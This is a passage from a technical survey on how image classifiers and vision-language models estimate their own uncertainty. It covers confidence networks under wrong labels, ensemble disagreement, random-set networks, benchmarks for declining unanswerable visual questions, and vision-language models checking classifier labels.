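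If the classifier then memorises the wrong labels, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for each of the 20 mislabelled dogs, and ConfidNet's target for those wrong answers is also 0.99.

An error is no easier to catch when most similar pictures share it. If 60% of blurred dogs have the label "cat" and the classifier has learned this proportion, it answers "cat" for all of them. ConfidNet's average target is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whereas with correct labels it would be 0.4. Because ConfidNet learned from the same annotators' labels, it makes these wrong answers look more reliable than they are.

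### Disagreement among separately trained networks

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2016, consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. Its answer comes from the average of their probabilities. Their disagreement gives a second measurement, based on entropy, which is the spread of a set of probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of the networks' H

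Suppose two networks each give a picture 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Their average is also 0.5 and 0.5. The average and both networks' predictions have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. Now suppose one network gives 0.99 for cat and the other gives 0.99 for dog. The average is still 0.5 and 0.5, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06, so the disagreement is about 0.64. Only the disagreement shows that the networks contradict each other, because the averaged confidence is the same in both cases.

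Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, tested ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks trained with different settings. They trained the networks on 266 ImageNet classes and used 266 visually different classes as unfamiliar ones. All the pictures came from ImageNet, so a difference in source could not reveal which ones were unfamiliar.

| Measure | Single network | Ensemble of five |
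|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar classes | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| AUROC for unfamiliar classes | 0.869 | 0.874 |
| Unfamiliar pictures flagged | 38.2% | 37.5% |

The ensemble was clearly better calibrated than the single network, but hardly better at recognising unfamiliar classes. With the threshold set to accept about 95% of familiar pictures, both missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. These results use the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also tried using the disagreement among the ensemble's networks and report that it did not perform well.

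Disagreement can also come from different kinds of input. In their 2026 work on recognising actions in video, Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of a combined prediction with the confidence of predictions made from each input alone, such as the video frames or the movement between them. On all four datasets, the combined prediction was less confident than at least one single-input prediction more often for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference ranged from 22.0% to 52.4%. This resembles the two-circuit explanation of how people catch errors, except that here the circuits receive different information.

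An ensemble of networks trained on the same wrong labels can still reveal the damage from random errors, because networks that have memorised those errors often disagree on new pictures. But it can't reveal a consistent error that every network learns, such as the label "cat" for blurred dogs.

### Representing ignorance explicitly

A probability of 0.5 for "cat" can mean that half of such pictures show cats, or that the network has no information either way. Some researchers want the network's output to distinguish these two cases. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) does this with a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them.

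Her illustration is a die with the 1 and 2 faces covered. If a covered face comes up, an observer can tell only that it was a 1 or a 2. For a fair die, the set {1, 2} therefore gets a weight of one third, and the observation gives no basis for dividing that weight between the two numbers.

Similarly, suppose that for one picture the network assigns 0.5 to {cat}, 0.1 to {dog} and 0.4 to {cat, dog}. The probability of a cat is then between 0.5 and 0.9, and the width of this range, 0.4, measures the network's ignorance. To get a single probability, we can split the 0.4 assigned to {cat, dog} equally, which gives 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. A network that assigned 0.7 to {cat} and 0.3 to {dog} would give the same probabilities with no ignorance. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only some of them.

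Manchingal reports that this network detects unfamiliar images better than traditional approaches. When she rotated a handwritten 3, the network's uncertainty was low up to 30 degrees in either direction and high beyond that. Across several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, the width of the range of possible probabilities had almost no correlation with confidence, whereas entropy was closely tied to it. The width therefore adds information that confidence lacks, but this doesn't make it a good detector of mistakes, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with confidence.

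Wrong labels are still a problem. A picture labelled "cat" counts as evidence for every set that contains "cat" and against every set that doesn't. If the picture shows a dog, the training target gives full belief to {cat} and none to {dog}. The format can express ignorance, but the target for a wrong label expresses none. If the network fits that target, its range for the picture becomes narrow and wrong.

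### Declining questions about an image

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so they can in principle decline without a special output for it. Many tests make this easier by offering an option to decline. According to *Dr. No* (2026), the multiple-choice version of the UNK-VQA benchmark includes an "Unanswerable" option. Another benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and also counts how often a model handles both correctly, so a model can't do well by always declining.

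He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that some of these tests also contain clues to whether a question is answerable. They trained a small classifier to predict this without seeing the picture, and it was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD. Another benchmark has unanswerable questions made by blanking out table cells, and a classifier that saw only the pictures detected one type of these questions with over 99% accuracy. *VisionTrap* (2025) likewise objects that missing content or artificial noise can be easy to spot.

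He and Chen therefore built a new test from unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording revealed the answer. They tested eight open and three closed models on 300 questions. They first asked each question without mentioning that it might be unanswerable, then asked the models to judge whether it could be answered from the picture.

| Models | Declined unanswerable questions, unprompted | Answered answerable questions, unprompted | Recognised unanswerable questions when asked | Recognised answerable questions when asked |
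|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (8) | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Closed (3) | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

Unless asked to identify unanswerable questions, the models almost always answered. When asked, they found most of the unanswerable questions but also rejected many that they could have answered, almost a third for the closed models. They therefore caught more unanswerable questions partly because they rejected more questions overall. Overall accuracy still rose, from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones.

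The researchers, He and Chen, also looked inside one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They averaged its internal state over answerable questions and over unanswerable ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The direction found in the judging task also separated the two kinds of question when the model was simply answering, with an AUROC of 0.90. So the model's internal state carried information about whether a question was answerable, but this had little effect on what the model wrote. They suspect this is because training mostly rewards giving an answer.

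Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains the model to decide whether to answer or decline before it writes anything else, using examples marked as answerable or unanswerable. This raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3% in the small model and from 59.3% to 88.7% in a larger one. A simpler method that only pushed the internal states of the two tasks closer together had almost no effect.

### Correcting an image label

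In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2025) used a vision-language model to check an image classifier's answers on ImageNet. The classifier proposed its five most probable classes. The vision-language model then answered whether the picture contained each object, starting with the most probable, and the first class to get a "yes" became the final label.

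In one example, a picture's official label was "microphone", but a ResNet-50 labelled it "bathing cap" because a man in the background wore a similar cap. GPT-4V rejected that label because the cap seemed to be part of a uniform and no water was visible.

An and colleagues report that this checking improved accuracy, even though such models are often worse than specialised classifiers at naming the object themselves. They cite ImageNet accuracies of 60.6% for GPT-4V and 74.8% for a CLIP classifier. Checking one proposed label is a different task from choosing among a thousand, and the language model can use general knowledge, such as where people wear bathing caps.

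However, this is an outside check, since one model corrects another's labels. It runs only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, so a confident mistake never reaches the second model.

A stricter test is whether a model can correct its own answer without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, checking a text-based solution with more text often failed or made the results worse. The results improved consistently, without outside information, when the model checked the same solution as an image, which gave it a second way of processing the problem.

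### Whether declining in words is different in kind

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture and then, when asked, judge that the picture does not contain the answer. A classifier's confidence cannot contradict its answer in this way. Because the second judgement is in words, the model can also use it in its next step. This is closer to what Dehaene and his colleagues describe, where information about a system's own limits is available to the rest of the system.

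The results for unprompted questions count against calling this reliable self-monitoring, because the models rarely used the judgement unless someone asked for it. Similarly, a classifier's confidence has no effect until a developer sets a threshold. The judgement is also mainly about the picture, and deciding that a photograph doesn't show what is behind a door is a different task from detecting that the model has mistaken a dog for a cat.

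The evidence behind the judgement also comes from a trained network. Developers who want the model to decline more often have to supply examples of when to do so. Someone has to label those examples, and the labels can be wrong. When people checked 100 of He and Chen's test questions, they found the annotations correct in 93% of cases.
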